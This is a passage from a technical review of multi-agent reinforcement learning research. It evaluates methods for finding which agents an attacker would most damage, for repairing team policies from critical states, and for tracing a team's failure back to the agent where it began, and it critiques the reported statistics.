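VAI avoids training a hostile policy for every candidate group by estimating the damage from recordings of normal play. It uses 100 episodes of the team cooperating as usual. From these it learns action values $Q_i$, and then a second value function that includes a penalty for compromised agents. Averaged over normal play, this function satisfies

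$$V_i(\epsilon_i, \xi) = r + \gamma V_i'(\epsilon_i, \xi) - (\epsilon_i + \xi + \epsilon_i \xi)\,\lVert Q_i \rVert,$$

where $V_i'$ is the value at the next step. The number $\epsilon_i$ says how far the attacker controls agent $i$, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely, and $\xi$ is the average of these numbers over the whole team. The last factor, $\lVert Q_i \rVert$, measures the overall size of the agent's action values. The penalty has three parts:

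- $\epsilon_i \lVert Q_i \rVert$ is the loss from agent $i$'s own bad actions.
- $\xi \lVert Q_i \rVert$ is the loss agent $i$ suffers because some of its teammates are hostile.
- $\epsilon_i \xi \lVert Q_i \rVert$ is the extra loss when both happen.

If the attacker fully controls 32 of 64 agents, $\xi$ is 0.5. A compromised agent's penalty is then $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$ times the size of its action values, and an uncompromised agent's penalty is 0.5 times the size of its action values. The formula comes from limiting how far the attacker can shift action probabilities and calculating the largest loss such a shift could cause.

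Once VAI has this function, it can build the group in two ways. The greedy version adds whichever agent lowers the team's estimated value most, and repeats this $k$ times. The learned version treats the $k$ choices as a game and trains a network by Q-learning to maximise the total drop, so it can choose a first agent that causes a smaller drop if this leads to a larger total. Learning the value function takes about an hour, after which the greedy version picks a group in under a second.

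### Results on 18 tasks

The researchers tested VAI in three environments, with six combinations of team size and group size in each. In Battle, two armies fight on a grid. In Taxi, the agents spread taxis across a city to match demand. Vicsek is a model of flocking in which the agents follow fixed rules instead of a learned policy. The researchers compared VAI with random choice, choosing the agents that have the most other agents in view, and three search methods including RTCA. They then trained a separate hostile policy for the group each method chose, and ran each test with five random seeds.

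The table shows the return for five of the tasks. Lower figures mean more damage, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Random choice | Best of the five alternatives | VAI, greedy | VAI, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, 8 of 64 compromised | 298.47 | 295.09 | 287.53 | 281.50 |
| Battle, 32 of 64 | −152.89 | −198.03 | −214.40 | −929.88 |
| Battle, 72 of 144 | −1809.01 | −2353.78 | −2579.80 | −2837.83 |
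| Taxi, 16 of 100 | 172.00 | 140.76 | 153.97 | 186.62 |
| Taxi, 36 of 100 | 884.49 | 793.71 | 770.14 | 652.10 |

Each version of VAI did more damage than all five alternatives in 17 of the 18 tasks, which is very unlikely to be luck. Some of the leads are small, though. With 8 of 64 agents compromised in Battle, the learned version lowered the return by only 17 more than random choice did, and the results for random choice varied by about 77. RTCA did the most damage in the remaining task, Taxi with 16 of 100 agents compromised, where the learned version did less damage than random choice.

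The figure of −929.88 is hard to explain. It is more than four times the greedy version's, whereas with 72 of 144 agents the learned version led by only 10%. When the attacker had 70% control over the same 32 agents, the returns were 55 for the learned version, 74 for the greedy one and 167 for random choice. Someone should repeat this experiment before citing it as evidence that learned selection is far better.

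PIANO, one of the alternatives, searches for the group that does most harm when its members act at random, then trains a hostile policy for that group only. Its results therefore help show whether damage from random actions is a good guide to damage from hostile ones. PIANO's groups did more damage than randomly chosen ones in all 6 Battle tasks but in only 5 of the other 12. EMAI also learns from random actions, so its scores may be unreliable for preparing against hostile control. This evidence is not conclusive, because PIANO was designed for social networks with known links, and the researchers had to improvise links based on which agents could see each other.

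All these figures are also lower limits on the possible harm. They measure the damage done by the most harmful policy that training found for each group, and a better-trained adversary might do more.

### Backup pairs and the limits of the estimate

VAI's estimates correlated strongly with the results of real attacks (0.97 in Battle and 0.91 in Taxi), which is good evidence that the value function predicts damage. However, larger groups do more damage almost regardless of who is in them, so if the comparison included groups of different sizes, size alone would produce much of the correlation. Showing that VAI can identify the most damaging choice of agents would require a high correlation among groups of the same size.

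A deeper problem is that the formula estimates the damage from a group of a given size as a fixed amount plus a separate contribution from each member. It accounts for hostile teammates only through $\xi$, the compromised share of the team, which is the same for every group of that size. In the four-agent team, A and B are interchangeable and should get the same contribution, as should C and D. The estimate for A and C must then lie halfway between the estimates for A and B and for C and D. If those two estimates matched the true losses of 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate for A and C would be 0.5, but the true loss is 0.2.

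Because VAI treats each agent's contribution to the damage as separate, it can find the group with the largest estimated damage by sorting the agents. This replaces an NP-hard problem with an easy one, but it also means VAI cannot recognise agents that back each other up. The paper proves that its method preserves the true worst group, but this can hold only if the share of compromised agents is all that matters about the hostile teammates. That may be roughly true of 64 similar soldiers on an open field, but it is a poor assumption for a team with a few specialised backups.

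The paper also claims that the learned version captures how compromised agents work together. The learned version can account for some agents becoming more vulnerable as the compromised share grows, which the greedy version ignores in its early choices. But the reward it learns from contains no information about particular pairs, so it cannot learn that A and B belong in the same group.

The penalty has two further weaknesses. First, it depends on the size of the action values rather than the differences between them. If an agent earns 10 whatever it does, a hostile controller gains nothing by changing its action, yet the penalty for controlling it is large. Second, VAI uses only data from normal play, so it has little information about actions the team never takes. Moghaddasi's proof implies that returns from the actions taken do not determine the values of the others. An agent could therefore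 look safe even if it has one ruinous action that it always avoids.

### What a vulnerability map explains

VAI can also score single agents, and the researchers mapped these scores by the agents' starting positions. In Battle, the most vulnerable agents are on the right, where they meet the enemy more often. In Taxi, they are near the centre, where most ride requests come from.

The vulnerability map explains something different from an importance score. EMAI's scores measure how much the return depends on an agent making its usual decisions, while the map estimates how much the team would lose if someone else took over the agent. A robot parked beside an emergency stop button may contribute nothing all day and still be the most dangerous one to lose control of. An operator deciding which robots to protect best against intrusion needs the vulnerability map, but it would not help explain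 why the team won.

The maps may also mostly show where the rewards are, since the penalty grows with the size of the action values. In Battle, VAI could be compared with the simple rule of choosing the agents on the right-hand side. If that rule did as much damage as VAI, the map would contain little information about the team's policy beyond the layout of the game.

A second pair of maps is more misleading. They mark one hostile agent and show how much each teammate's estimated value falls. The paper interprets the Battle map as showing that the hostile agent mainly disrupts others in its row. But the calculation uses only the share of hostile agents (1 in 64), not which agent is hostile, so marking a different agent would give its teammates the same figures. The map therefore cannot show that the marked agent affects its own row. It only shows which agents would lose the most estimated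 value if an unspecified teammate were hostile.

To test the claim about the row, a researcher would need to train a hostile policy for one agent in each of several rows and record whose behaviour changes. To test the choice of group, the researcher could take VAI's top eight agents, swap one or two for agents with lower scores, and train a hostile policy for each version of the group. If a swap increases the damage, the replacement probably matters in combination with the others in a way its own score does not reflect.

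## Using the scores to repair a policy

Importance scores may also help to improve a team. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends explanations of critical steps for debugging because they highlight the most influential moments. The scores can show where to change a policy, but not what the agent should do instead. If they pick out marine 12 at step 40, for example, somebody still has to find a better action for that marine.

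### Importance and room for improvement

Even as a guide to where to act, the score has a weakness. Masking measures how much worse a random action is than the agent's usual one, whereas a repair depends on how much better the best action is. If $Q(s,a)$ is the return the team can expect after action $a$, and $a_\pi$ is the agent's usual action, then

$$\text{importance} = Q(s,a_\pi) - \operatorname{mean}_a Q(s,a), \qquad \text{headroom} = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_\pi).$$

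In the earlier example, if the striker's shot at an open goal is worth 0.8 and a random action is worth 0.1, the striker's importance is 0.7 and the headroom is zero. If the idle defender's usual action and a random one are both worth about 0.5, but one particular run is worth 0.7, the defender's importance is zero and the headroom is 0.2. The value-based gap between the best action and the average one is the sum of importance and headroom, so it also ranks the striker first (0.7 against 0.2).

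Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in the RICE paper that an agent may already take the best action in a critical state, in which case more training there is wasted, and they suggest leaving out states where the policy has settled. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) instead defines critical states as those where changing the policy brings the largest gains. In a task where an agent fetches a key to open a door, its method marks picking up the key and some of the steps towards it as critical.

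Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, tested how much the choice of location matters by applying the same training in two different places. They worked with Gemma, a language model that uses software tools over several turns of a conversation. For each candidate turn, they sampled several responses and then reran the rest of the conversation several times after each one. This splits the variation in the reward $z$ into two parts:

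$$\operatorname{Var}(z) = \operatorname{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid a]\big) + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\operatorname{Var}(z \mid a)\big]$$

The first part comes from the choice of response $a$, and the second from luck afterwards. They trained the turn with the larger first part if there was also headroom.

In one set of tasks, Gemma needed a tool that became available only partway through. The method selected the turn after the tool appeared, and training that turn raised accuracy from 14% to 28.3%. Training the turn before it lowered accuracy to 9.5%. In tasks with a missing piece of information, the method selected the earlier turn, and training it raised accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3%, compared with 44.5% for training the later turn. The figures for the rejected turns come from single training runs, but the large difference in the first set is good evidence that the choice of turn affects accuracy.

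The correction also matters. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained Gemma to copy fixed target responses at the turn they had selected in the missing-tool tasks, even the best version ended 6 points below where it started. It had learned to call the tool even when it should have held back. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, also distinguish locating a mistake from repairing it in teams of language models, and they find that automated repair has received much less attention.

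### EDGE: random actions that led to a win

To repair an agent, Guo and colleagues look for better actions by trying random ones:

1. Collect episodes that the agent lost, and use EDGE to find the five consecutive steps that mattered most in each.
2. Replay each episode up to those steps and take random actions there. Do this ten times per episode.
3. If a replay ends in a win, store the states and random actions from those steps in a look-up table.
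4. In new games, take the stored action whenever the current state matches one in the table. Otherwise follow the original policy.

Over 500 games, this raised the win rate by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.21 in the penalty-kick game. When other explanation methods chose the steps in Pong, three of the four lowered the win rate, by up to 3.66 points. In the penalty-kick game, one of the other methods also raised the win rate by 1.21 points.

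A win after random actions doesn't prove that the actions were good. Suppose chance events later in the game give the agent a 10% chance of winning a replay whatever it does at the critical steps. Ten replays will then include at least one win 65% of the time, and the table will collect many actions that made no difference. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the table can contain false positives and suggest following it only some of the time. It would be better to replay each winning sequence with new random draws and keep only those that usually win.

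The gains also proved hard to repeat. In the StateMask paper, Cheng and colleagues tried the table again on You-Shall-Not-Pass and the penalty-kick game. With EDGE choosing the steps, the win rate rose by 0.00 points in both games, and the largest gain with any explanation was 0.75 points. Three people worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably wasn't the reason. The matching rule may have been. In games with continuous states, Guo and colleagues count two states as the same only if their summed differences are below 0.0001. If new games rarely come that close to a stored state, the table would almost never affect play, which would explain why all four explanations produced a gain of exactly 0.00 in the penalty-kick game.

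### StateMask: more training from the critical stretch

Cheng and colleagues replaced the table with further training. They replayed an episode up to the start of its most critical stretch, then had the agent play from there to the end of the game, learning better actions by trial and error. Because training changes the network, a correction can also carry over to similar states.

The win rate rose by 1.87 points in Pong, 2.42 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, 2.40 in Connect 4 and 0.47 in DouDizhu. Cheng and colleagues left out three of their ten agents, including the one for StarCraft II, because these were already close to optimal. Repairs guided by StateMask gained the most in every game they tried, but some of the leads were small. In Connect 4, training from the steps that EDGE chose gained 2.00 points, compared with 2.40 for StateMask. Some of the improvement may therefore come from additional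 training, regardless of which steps it starts from.

The standard deviations make the gains look more certain than they are. In Pong, the gain of 1.87 points has a standard deviation of 0.12, which is what three sets of 500 games would give if the repaired agent won nine, nine and ten more games than before. For an agent that wins 95% of the time, the win rate would typically vary by about a point between independent sets of 500 games by chance. The three sets probably shared starting positions or random draws. If so, their agreement is only weak evidence that the gain would hold in new games.

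### RICE: mixing critical and ordinary starting points

An agent that trains only from critical states gets no practice at reaching them, so RICE also trains from the normal beginning of the game. With probability $p$, it plays an episode with the trained policy, finds the most critical state and starts training from there. Otherwise, it starts from the beginning. Setting $p$ to 0.25 or 0.5 generally worked best, and performance was lower when all the training started from one kind of state.

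RICE also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$R' = R + \lambda \left\lVert f(s') - \hat f(s') \right\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is a fixed network with random weights, and $\hat f$ is a second network that learns to predict its output. The prediction error is large in states the agent has rarely visited and shrinks as the agent returns to them. The weight $\lambda$ scales this bonus, which is meant to break habits that ordinary training has not.

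Cheng and colleagues compared RICE with ordinary further training, with StateMask's training from critical states only, and with a version of RICE that picks its "critical" states at random. The table gives final performance in six of their eight tasks. Higher is better in every task, including those with negative figures.

| Task | Before | Ordinary training | Critical states only | RICE, random states | RICE |
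|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3559.44 | 3638.75 | 3652.06 | 3648.98 | 3663.91 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2024.09 | 2133.31 | 2085.28 | 2132.01 | 2138.89 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Evading a malware detector (%) | 42.20 | 49.33 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

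Comparing RICE with the random version shows how much of the gain comes from the explanation. In the four simulated robot tasks, the random version achieved 86% to 94% of RICE's improvement, so the choice of states hardly mattered. In mining, driving and malware it achieved only 21% to 42%, and in network defence it made the agent worse. Explanations seem to be useful for some repairs and nearly irrelevant to others.

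Training only from critical states made the agent worse in network defence and driving. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which they examined in a separate malware experiment where the original agent succeeded 33.8% of the time. After training only from critical states, the agent succeeded 50.8% of the time when tested from such states, but only 36.2% from the normal start. Some of this difference may arise because critical states are easier places to begin. Stronger evidence comes from ordinary further training, which reached 38.8% from the normal start, slightly better than the targeted training. After the targeted training, the agent also chose the same type of file change in 99% of its actions. Training from a mix of critical and normal starting points raised the success rate to 58.4%, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 68.2%.

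RICE needs a policy that already visits most of the states a good policy would visit. Cheng and colleagues found that RICE did no better than the exploration bonus alone in Mountain Car, a task where a car has to get out of a valley. The trained agent stayed near its starting point, so its critical states were no help.

These experiments also involve single agents. Repairing one agent in a team requires deciding whether its teammates keep learning in the meantime. If they don't, the repaired agent may come to depend on their existing mistakes. If they do, a different agent may become critical during training, and the scores will need updating.

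### Repairing the reward

One of the largest improvements in the RICE paper came from researchers using an explanation to find a flaw in the reward. In the malware task, the agent often repeated the same action several times. RICE's mask gave the first of these actions a high score and the others very low ones, although they all earned similar rewards. Cheng and colleagues found that the reward compared each new state with the start of the episode instead of the previous step. They corrected the formula, tripled the intermediate rewards and trained a new agent. It evaded the detector 72.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the original agent and 57.5% after RICE improved it. They made both changes to the reward at once, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

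Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also patch the reward. Their patches lower a learned reward in selected situations, and the agent learns what to do instead through further training, so whoever makes the patch only needs to know where the reward is too high. Average returns rose in four of five simulated environments. A lower reward discourages an action but does not rule it out. In one task, enforcing the rules while the agent was running prevented more violations than patching did, though the agent also earned less reward.

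### EMAI: copying actions from good episodes

To repair a team, Chen and colleagues store examples from its own best episodes. Whenever EMAI marks an agent as critical in a high-reward episode, they save what the agent observed and what it did. In later episodes, they take the critical agent at each step and look for the most similar stored observation, measured by the Manhattan distance

$$d(o,o') = \sum_k |o_k - o'_k|,$$

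where $o_k$ is the $k$-th number in the observation. If the distance is below a threshold and the stored action differs from the one the policy has chosen, the stored action replaces it.

The threshold can be a poor guide to whether two situations call for the same action. If 200 numbers each differ by 0.01, the distance is 2. If the only difference is a change of 1 in the number recording whether an enemy is in range, the distance is 1. A threshold that treats the first pair as similar will also treat the second pair as similar, although the agent should probably act differently depending on whether an enemy is in range.

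The table shows the change in return over 500 episodes with each method choosing which agent to patch. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Task | EMAI | StateMask | Value-based | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC 1c3s5z | +0.75 (0.24) | +0.19 (0.17) | +0.37 (0.13) | +0.22 (0.16) |
| SMAC 27m_vs_30m | +1.11 (0.12) | +0.89 (0.16) | +0.84 (0.18) | +0.90 (0.22) |
| SMAC 8m | +0.92 (0.56) | +0.71 (0.41) | +0.26 (0.51) | +0.51 (0.59) |
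| Football, counter-attack | +1.44 (0.50) | +0.07 (0.64) | −0.63 (0.64) | +0.01 (0.55) |
| Football, 3 vs 1 | +0.33 (0.41) | +0.03 (0.42) | −0.06 (0.58) | −0.09 (0.46) |
| MPE-spread | +12.57 (0.77) | +10.56 (1.39) | +10.01 (0.92) | +8.03 (1.24) |
| MPE-reference | +0.72 (1.11) | +0.24 (1.04) | +0.14 (0.80) | +0.13 (1.06) |

EMAI had the largest gain on every task. Its advantage was clearest in the football counter-attack (GRF-counter_attack in the paper), where patching with EMAI gained 1.44 and patching with value-based scores lost 0.63. On MPE-reference, EMAI's gain of 0.72 was smaller than its standard deviation of 1.11. If the standard deviation measures variation between repeated experiments, as seemed likely for the attack results, the patch may have had no effect on that task.

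On 27m_vs_30m, every method gained between 0.84 and 1.11. The three alternatives were about as good as random choice at finding important marines on this map, yet patching the marines they chose achieved 76% to 81% of EMAI's gain. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the stored actions, regardless of which marine received them. EMAI's choice of marine seems to have added about 0.2.

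Patching a random marine would test this directly. If that also gained about 0.9, most of the gain would be due to the stored actions. Patching all 27 marines would test whether the patch should be limited to the critical agent. If the team gained 5 points, there would be little reason to limit it. If the team lost 3, the patch would be harmful when used widely, and patching only one agent would avoid that harm.

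Chen and colleagues' description suggests that each method builds its store from the agents it marks as critical. If so, the methods differ both in which agent they patch and in which actions they have available. To separate these two differences, one could run EMAI's choice of agent with StateMask's store, and vice versa.

The stored actions come from the team's own policy, so they can steer the team towards what it already does in its better episodes but are unlikely to teach it anything new. A high return also doesn't show that every action in the episode was good, and an action that worked may have depended on what a teammate did. A footballer who copies a pass to the left wing from a winning episode will lose the ball if the winger has gone right this time, and the passer's own observation may not show which way the winger went.

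### A patch that is usually right and still does harm

Suppose a patch replaces 20 actions in an episode and is right 60% of the time. Each good replacement adds 0.1 to the return and each bad one takes away 0.2. The team gains $12 \times 0.1 = 1.2$ and loses $8 \times 0.2 = 1.6$, so the patch lowers the return by 0.4.

In general, if a good replacement gains $g$ and a bad one loses $l$, a patch helps on average only when its accuracy is above

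$$\frac{l}{g+l}.$$

Here the patch has to be right more than two thirds of the time. For a more important agent, a bad replacement might lose 0.5, which would raise that threshold to 83%. Critical agents are risky to patch because their usual actions are often good and mistakes do more harm.

A stricter matching threshold may help. If it cut the number of replacements from 20 to 8 but raised the accuracy to 90%, the average gain would be $7.2 \times 0.1 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. Chen and colleagues' results would be easier to interpret if the paper reported the number of replacements and the gain per replacement for each method.

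### DMAC: making a team less dependent on critical links

An engineer can also leave the critical part unchanged and train the team to cope without it. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams that exchange messages. In teams trained with T2MAC, an existing method, 30% of the links between agents carried nearly 70% of the communication, so losing a few links could disable the whole team.

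The DMAC method first trains an adversary to find the critical links. Each pair of agents has a masking agent that can cut the link between them, so a team of nine has 36. The adversary gets a higher reward when the team does badly and a lower one when it cuts many links. DMAC then retrains the team's communication policy while the adversary cuts links, so the agents have to find other ways to share information.

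On the StarCraft map 1c3s5z, a T2MAC team won 81.2% of its battles normally and 27.8% when an attacker sent it misleading messages. After DMAC training, these rates rose to 83.7% and 60.4%. Across four tasks and two communication methods, DMAC raised the win rate under this attack by 25 to 36 points and the normal win rate by 2 to 6 points. This test is more independent of the training than many of the other tests are, because DMAC trains with missing messages and the attack uses false ones.

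The agents spread their messages more evenly after DMAC, but not by enough to easily explain such a large improvement. In StarCraft, the busiest link carried 5.8 times as much traffic as the quietest before DMAC and 2.8 times as much afterwards. The agents may also have learned to rely less on any message. Ma and colleagues mainly compare DMAC with two other defences, which pool messages or try to restore altered ones. Retraining the team with randomly chosen links cut would show how much of the improvement comes from finding the critical links.

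### Signs of a bad patch

A patch can raise the average return and still be a bad one. Several signs are easy to check:

- The agent does better from the critical states but not from the normal start, as in RICE's malware experiment.
- The patch breaks games that the team used to win. If it turns 30 defeats into wins and 25 wins into defeats over 500 games, the win rate rises by one point, but the team has become unreliable in new places.
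- The patch almost never acts, in which case it can't have caused the gain, or it acts so often that it has in effect replaced the policy.
- The agent now takes the same action nearly everywhere.
- The return rises, but so do collisions, energy use or other costs that the reward leaves out.

Comparing the patched policy with a good one can also mislead. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, Zhu and Chang (2026) had several programs repair a hotel's pricing policy in a simulator. The programs received reports on how the policy's prices differed from those of a reference policy in 12 kinds of situation, but not the right price for any particular case. A search program got the overall mix of prices about right, and closer to the reference policy's than a language model did, but it used those prices in the wrong cases. It reduced revenue per available room from 102.75 to 98.91, while the language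 model raised it to 108.47, close to the reference policy's 108.75.

### Testing a repair

Zhu and Chang also ran a placebo test that would also work for importance scores. They shuffled the reports so that each described the wrong kind of situation, and the language model's repair brought revenue down to 94.30. They gave this version only 10 attempts at a repair instead of 125, but 5 attempts with the correct reports had been enough to reach 105.50. The language model was therefore using the information about where the errors were. A simple program that converted the same reports directly into prices reached 107.90, so most of the gain didn't need a language model.

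For a patched team, the equivalent is to change one part of the repair at a time:

| Control | What a gain as large as the original repair's would suggest |
|---|---|
| Patch a random agent equally often | The choice of agent adds little |
| Patch the lowest-ranked agent | The ranking is no guide to where repairs help |
| Patch every agent | Choosing one agent is unnecessary |
| Patch the top-ranked agent with stored actions from unrelated situations | Matching the situation adds little |
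| Continue ordinary training for the same number of steps | Targeted training adds little |

The final test has to use episodes that were not used to build the patch, set its threshold or choose between versions. Zhu and Chang reserved 5,000 episodes for this and used them only after selecting a repair. For a team, some of these episodes should also include new starting positions and opponents, since a table of stored actions may work only in games that unfold like the ones used to build it.

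Detecting a gain of one to three points takes many more than 500 games. If a team wins about 90% of the time, the difference in win rate between two independent sets of 500 games has a standard error of 1.9 points. Reducing that to half a point takes about 7,200 games with the patch and 7,200 without it. Using the same random draws with and without the patch, as in Moghaddasi's reruns, can reduce the number of games needed. In Zhu and Chang's comparison of the language model's repair with the reference policy, pairing episodes this way cut the margin of error to about a third, which would otherwise have taken about nine times as many episodes.

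## Tracing a failure to the agent that started it

A patch can also go to the wrong agent. Suppose one warehouse robot picks boxes, a second carries them and a third loads the truck. The first robot's gripper slips, so it sets boxes down slightly crooked but otherwise behaves normally. The second robot rarely met crooked boxes in training, so it begins to hesitate and switch between ways of lifting them. The third robot still works well, but because every box passes through it, the team's performance would drop most if it acted randomly.

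The engineer needs to fix the first robot, but an importance score would pick out the third, and an alarm for erratic behaviour would pick out the second. A high importance score doesn't mean anything has gone wrong. The alarm depends on how strongly an agent reacts, so a sensitive agent can set it off by reacting to a teammate's small mistake before the teammate itself looks unusual.

*Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent where a failure begins Patient-0. Its white-box method for finding that agent has two stages. The first finds which agent looks unstable earliest, and the second checks whether a teammate made it unstable.

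### Finding the first unstable agent

The first stage measures how easily a small change in what an agent sees could upset its choice of action. For agent $i$, let $a^*$ be the action its policy currently rates most probable. The method calculates

$$J_i(o_i) = -\log \pi_i(a^* \mid o_i),$$

which is close to zero when the agent is almost certain to choose $a^*$ and grows as that probability falls. The gradient of $J_i$ gives a straight-line prediction of how $J_i$ will change when a little noise $\eta$ shifts the observation. The instability signal is the error in that prediction:

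$$\mathcal{L}_i = J_i(o_i + \eta) - \left[ J_i(o_i) + \nabla J_i(o_i)^\top \eta \right]$$

For example, if the agent gives $a^*$ a probability of 0.9, $J_i$ is about 0.11. Suppose the gradient predicts that the noise will raise $J_i$ to 0.13, but the probability of $a^*$ drops to 0.72. Then $J_i$ becomes 0.33 and the signal is 0.20. A large signal means that the policy is strongly nonlinear at this point, so a slightly different view could lead to quite different behaviour.

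Shefin and colleagues record the normal range of each agent's signal over episodes without failures. In a new episode, the first agent whose signal goes well outside its range becomes the candidate for Patient-0. The method doesn't use the reward, so it could also flag an agent hovering between two equally good landmarks.

### Tracing the alarm back

The second stage uses critics. In MADDPG, one of the two training algorithms in the experiments, each agent has its own critic, which estimates a value $Q_i$ from the full state and all agents' actions. The other algorithm, HATRPO, has a critic that doesn't take actions as input, so Shefin and colleagues fit an extra critic to recorded episodes.

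They treat $-Q_i$ as a cost to agent $i$ and calculate how it responds to the action $a_j$ of a teammate $j$:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial (-Q_i)}{\partial a_j}, \qquad G_{ij} = \lVert g_{ij} \rVert, \qquad D_{ij} = g_{ij}^\top H_{ij}\, g_{ij}$$

Here $H_{ij}$ contains the second derivatives of the cost with respect to $a_j$. $G_{ij}$ is the strength of the teammate's influence, and the sign of $D_{ij}$ shows whether that influence speeds up or tails off as the teammate's action moves further. If the action moves a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the cost fastest, the cost rises by roughly

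$$\epsilon\, G_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \frac{D_{ij}}{G_{ij}^2}.$$

With $G_{ij} = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the first term is 1. If $D_{ij}$ is 8, the second term adds 0.25 and the link amplifies the deviation; if $D_{ij}$ is −8, it subtracts 0.25 and the link damps the deviation.

The trace then follows the amplifying links backwards:

1. Start with the agent that set off the alarm, and look at a short window of steps leading up to it.
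2. For each teammate, add up how far its own instability signal strayed from normal, with more weight on recent steps. Count only the steps on which $D_{ij}$ was positive.
3. Move to the teammate with the largest total.
4. Repeat from there until the largest total is negligible or belongs to an agent already in the chain. The last agent reached is the source.

Step 2 matters for anyone reimplementing the method, because the formula doesn't match how Shefin and colleagues describe the trace when they discuss their examples. They describe it as weighted by influence, but as written, the formula uses the critic only to select which steps count. It leaves $G_{ij}$ out of the total, so a teammate with almost no influence on the flagged agent would count in full whenever $D_{ij}$ was positive. $G_{ij}$ does appear in the "contagion graph" they draw for people to read, where each arrow shows how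 strong a link was, how often it amplified deviations and how long the failure took to spread along it.

One of the paper's five-agent episodes of Simple Spread shows why the second stage is useful. An attacker controlled agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Agent 3's signal barely changed, but agent 1's crossed its threshold at step 7 and set off the alarm. The trace led from agent 1 back to agent 3.

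### How often the method finds the source

To measure accuracy, Shefin and colleagues made one agent take its worst action and checked whether the method identified that agent. They used 500 episodes of Simple Spread for each team size and 100 episodes of a StarCraft battle with three units on each side. The correction rate in the table covers only cases where the alarm was raised for an agent further down the chain rather than the one that started the failure.

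| Task | Algorithm | First stage alone | Correction rate | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 vs 3 | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 vs 3 | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

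The combined accuracy of 88.2% to 99.4% is far better than guessing, which would be right 33% of the time with three agents and 20% with five. Most of this accuracy comes from the first stage. The correction rates in the paper's table range from 40.1% to 70.8%, but its text gives a highest rate of 76.9%, which does not appear in the table.

The StarCraft result for MADDPG is puzzling. The first stage was wrong in 16% of cases, so correcting 70.8% of those would have raised the accuracy to about 95%, not 88.2%. Perhaps many of the errors were of another kind, such as cases with no alarm. Or the trace may have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones, in which case an engineer would sometimes do better without it.

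Shefin and colleagues don't compare their method with any other, because earlier detectors weren't designed to find the original source of a failure. But a very simple rule might have done as well. The attack overrides the agent's action, and anyone with white-box access can see how probable each action was under the agent's own policy. The first agent to take a very improbable action is probably the one under attack. This rule would fail if the error came from the policy itself or from a faulty sensor. The Patient-0 method could be much more valuable in those cases, but the experiments don't include any.

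The method also assumes that each failure has a single source. Two robots with the same software fault could go wrong independently, and the trace would still end at only one of them. Backups cause a related difficulty. If A stops and then B stops in the four-agent team from earlier, A failed first, but the loss occurred only because both failed, and repairing either agent would undo it.

### The same bad action at two moments

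Shefin and colleagues tested the links between agents in a separate experiment, because naming the right agent doesn't show that those links are real. They used the links to predict when an attack would have the most effect. For each ordered pair of agents in an episode, they chose a critical moment, when $G_{ij}$ was high and $D_{ij}$ was positive, and a robust moment, when $G_{ij}$ was low and $D_{ij}$ was zero or negative. In separate runs, they made agent $j$ take an equally strong attack action at each moment, then compared what followed over windows of the same length.

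This design is stricter than the RRD in one respect, because it changes only the moment and keeps the attacker, victim and episode the same. It produced 3,000 comparisons for three-agent Simple Spread, 10,000 for the five-agent version and 600 for StarCraft. The table shows how often the critical moment had the worse result on each measure. If the predictions contained no information, every figure would be about 50%.

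| Algorithm | Task | Longer instability | Worse reward measure | Worse Q-value measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Simple Spread, 3 agents | 77.7% | 48.4% | 51.2% |
| MADDPG | Simple Spread, 5 agents | 71.3% | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| MADDPG | StarCraft, 3 vs 3 | 54.5% | 47.7% | 53.2% |
| HATRPO | Simple Spread, 3 agents | 74.0% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| HATRPO | Simple Spread, 5 agents | 82.4% | 56.6% | 72.1% |
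| HATRPO | StarCraft, 3 vs 3 | 59.7% | 52.7% | 45.7% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that instability reveals weaknesses that measures of performance miss. This is plausible because the whole team shares one reward, so teammates can make up for one agent's problems and hide them in the total. An agent that stays unstable may also do harm after the comparison has ended.

But the same figures could mean that the explanation predicts what happens inside the agents' networks but predicts little about what happens to the team. Under MADDPG, the critical moment had the worse reward measure in 47.7% to 51.2% of comparisons, so using the explanation to decide when the team most needed protection would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

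The Q-value results are harder to dismiss. A critical moment is defined as one where, according to the critic, agent $j$'s action strongly affects agent $i$'s value. Yet in three-agent Simple Spread with MADDPG, attacking at that moment had the worse effect on value only 51.2% of the time. A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but the attack replaces the whole action, so the derivative may not predict the attack's effect. The critic may also be wrong about actions the team rarely takes, as Moghaddasi's critics were about single actions.

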